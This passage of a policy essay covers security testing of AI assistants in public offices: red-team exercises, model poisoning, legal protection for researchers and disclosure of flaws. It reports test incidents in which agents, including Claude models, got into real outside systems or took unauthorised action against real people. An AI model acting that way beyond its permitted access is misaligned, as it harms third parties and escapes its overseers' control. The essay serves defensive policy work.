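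The participants worked through two scenarios. In one, opportunistic attackers exploited a flaw in an open model and stole data through an AI office assistant, which is close to what could happen at the benefits office. In the other, a state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system.

ANSSI had called the exercise because it thought AI and cybersecurity specialists did not cooperate enough, and the discussions supported this view. The participants agreed that an AI system is first of all a computer system, so ordinary security still comes first. They also recommended penetration tests of the models themselves, both manual and automated, including prompt injection. They wanted organisations to test a limited version of a system before its full release, and to keep a manual procedure ready for critical work in case the AI has to be switched off.

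ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that many participants would respond to an attack by disconnecting the compromised system from the internet but leaving it on, so that investigators could still examine it. They also complained that buyers have no standard security criteria for choosing a model.

These conclusions are not binding on the participants or the organisers, and most would have surprised few specialists. The exercise kit may be the more lasting result. It is free and in English, and an office could use it to check in an afternoon whether anyone there knows how to turn off its AI assistant.

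### A proposal for government-led attacks on AI companies

In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne proposed a more ambitious exercise, in which the US government would pay for regular attacks on the leading AI companies. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The defences were still inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

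The proposal splits the work, because few teams are good at both breaking into networks and corrupting models. Intelligence agencies would try to reach a company's training data, computers and development tools. Private firms that specialise in AI would be given some of that access at the start and try to sabotage a model or make it serve an attacker. They would have every advantage in the first round, including knowledge of the defences, and fewer in each later round. The rounds would show how much of an advantage an attacker needs to defeat the company's defences.

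One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or are classed as critical infrastructure.

The obvious objection is the cost to companies, which would have to supply staff, replicas and repairs even if the government paid for the exercises. Attacking copies of the training system would avoid the largest losses. RAND, which studied seven American security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, warns that overly strict security requirements can create barriers for small firms. Requiring tests only of companies with federal contracts above a certain size would spare most small firms. For the largest developers, the cost seems small compared with the damage a poisoned model could do across the government.

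Banerjee and Aarne want the test results classified so that they don't become a guide for attackers, with anonymised lessons shared with the participating companies. The benefits office would then not know whether its own supplier had done badly. The government could at least tell agencies which products to restrict, without explaining how the attack worked.

The exercises would also give intelligence agencies conflicting roles. An agency that spies on foreign networks would learn about weaknesses in models that foreign governments also use, and it might prefer to keep one secret. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. For these exercises, a simpler rule would be better, under which the team reports every flaw it finds to the company. A company would be unwise to volunteer unless it has this promise in writing.

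European bank testing offers a partial model. Under DORA, the bank normally hires the testers and the supervisor oversees the exercise, so the state can demand a realistic attack without carrying it out. But private testers lack an intelligence agency's knowledge, which is the main reason to involve the government.

### When the test itself does harm

Testing on a copy keeps most attacks away from real claimants, but only if the copy is cut off from everything else. In 2026 several expert organisations found that their test environments were less safe than they had assumed. They were running capability evaluations, but anyone who uses an AI agent to attack another system runs a similar risk.

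Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. They mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

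Irregular's environments were also involved in incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the firm said this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning no model had broken out of a sealed environment. The distinction is fair but little comfort to the organisations affected. When several developers depend on one testing firm, a single mistake in its settings can affect all of them.

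Tests run by governments can also go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the misuse filters switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that some outcomes had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers. It now requires a reason for internet access and is adding tools to monitor each test in real time.

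The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, gives general advice on avoiding such incidents to organisations that test AI for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, especially where the AI can run code, use credentials or reach a network. It recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, then give it as little access as possible, with credentials that expire quickly. It also recommends that they monitor the test, keep people in charge of it and practise shutting it down. The agency warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible after a case in which the prompt was wrong.

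A benefits office should follow the guidance when setting up the copy, even though the guidance does not cover live systems and is mainly meant for other readers. For example, if the assistant can send email, the network should block every outgoing message from the copy, regardless of the assistant's instructions. Somebody should then try to send a message from the copy and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

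The findings can also do harm if they leak. A useful report contains the exact letters that worked, which would save the fraud ring months of effort. The office can keep those letters in a separate file for the people who make and check the repairs, and give everyone else a description. It should be especially careful with the list of flaws it has decided not to fix.

### Outside researchers and the law

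Legal protection for researchers who have no contract varies by country. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It covers research on security flaws in computers and online services, and people may disagree about whether that includes talking a model into breaking its rules.

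Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, as long as they do no more than necessary and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority. Requiring a prompt report is a good condition because it distinguishes researchers from intruders who claim to be researchers after getting caught.

Without waiting for a new law, a benefits office can publish an address for reports, say which tests it allows and promise not to take legal action against people who keep to those limits. It can't make that promise for its supplier, so it should ask for a matching promise in the contract. It should also forbid outsiders from testing the live service with other people's files, however good their intentions.

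### Who should hear about a flaw that many agencies share?

Suppose the office's testers find a style of letter that makes the assistant ignore its instructions, and forty other agencies use the same model. The office can restrict its own assistant the same day, but the other agencies don't know that they need to restrict theirs.

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the supplier first and don't publish it until a fix is ready. Participants in the French exercise wanted to extend this practice, called coordinated disclosure, to AI, but they recognized two difficulties. Changing a model can break the adjustments customers have made to it, and it may be difficult to say exactly which words trigger the flaw. ANSSI lists some alternatives to a full fix, such as stronger filters around the model or a temporary replacement.

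If a proper repair may take months or never arrive, the case for keeping quiet until then is much weaker. Agencies should hear early, because they can protect themselves without a repair by removing a permission or having a person approve certain changes. The office should tell the supplier and the national cybersecurity agency at once, and that agency should tell the other forty which product is affected and what to switch off. It can leave out the wording of the letter, since every extra copy makes a leak more likely. The warning also has to make sense to the people who run the AI. Participants in the French exercise noted that security bulletins are often hard for data scientists to follow, though they may be the ones expected to act on them.

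Banerjee and Aarne suggest a permanent centre where AI developers, data centre operators and American security agencies would exchange such warnings. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for something similar for the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI. A flaw in a shared model concerns both its developers and its users, so a centre would need to include both.

Companies should not be the only ones to decide whether a problem is serious enough to disclose. Google learned in July that its model had broken into outside systems during tests by Irregular, but it said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to a press report that the blogger Willison quotes. Google may have had reasonable grounds for thinking the incidents did not warrant public disclosure, but other developers that used the same testing firm would have wanted to know. A contract can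 require the supplier to report any successful attack on the model within a few days.

If the office discovers that somebody has already used the flaw, it also has to tell the claimants. It should first warn those who are hiding from someone, such as a former partner, because a warning about a leaked address is most useful before that person finds them.
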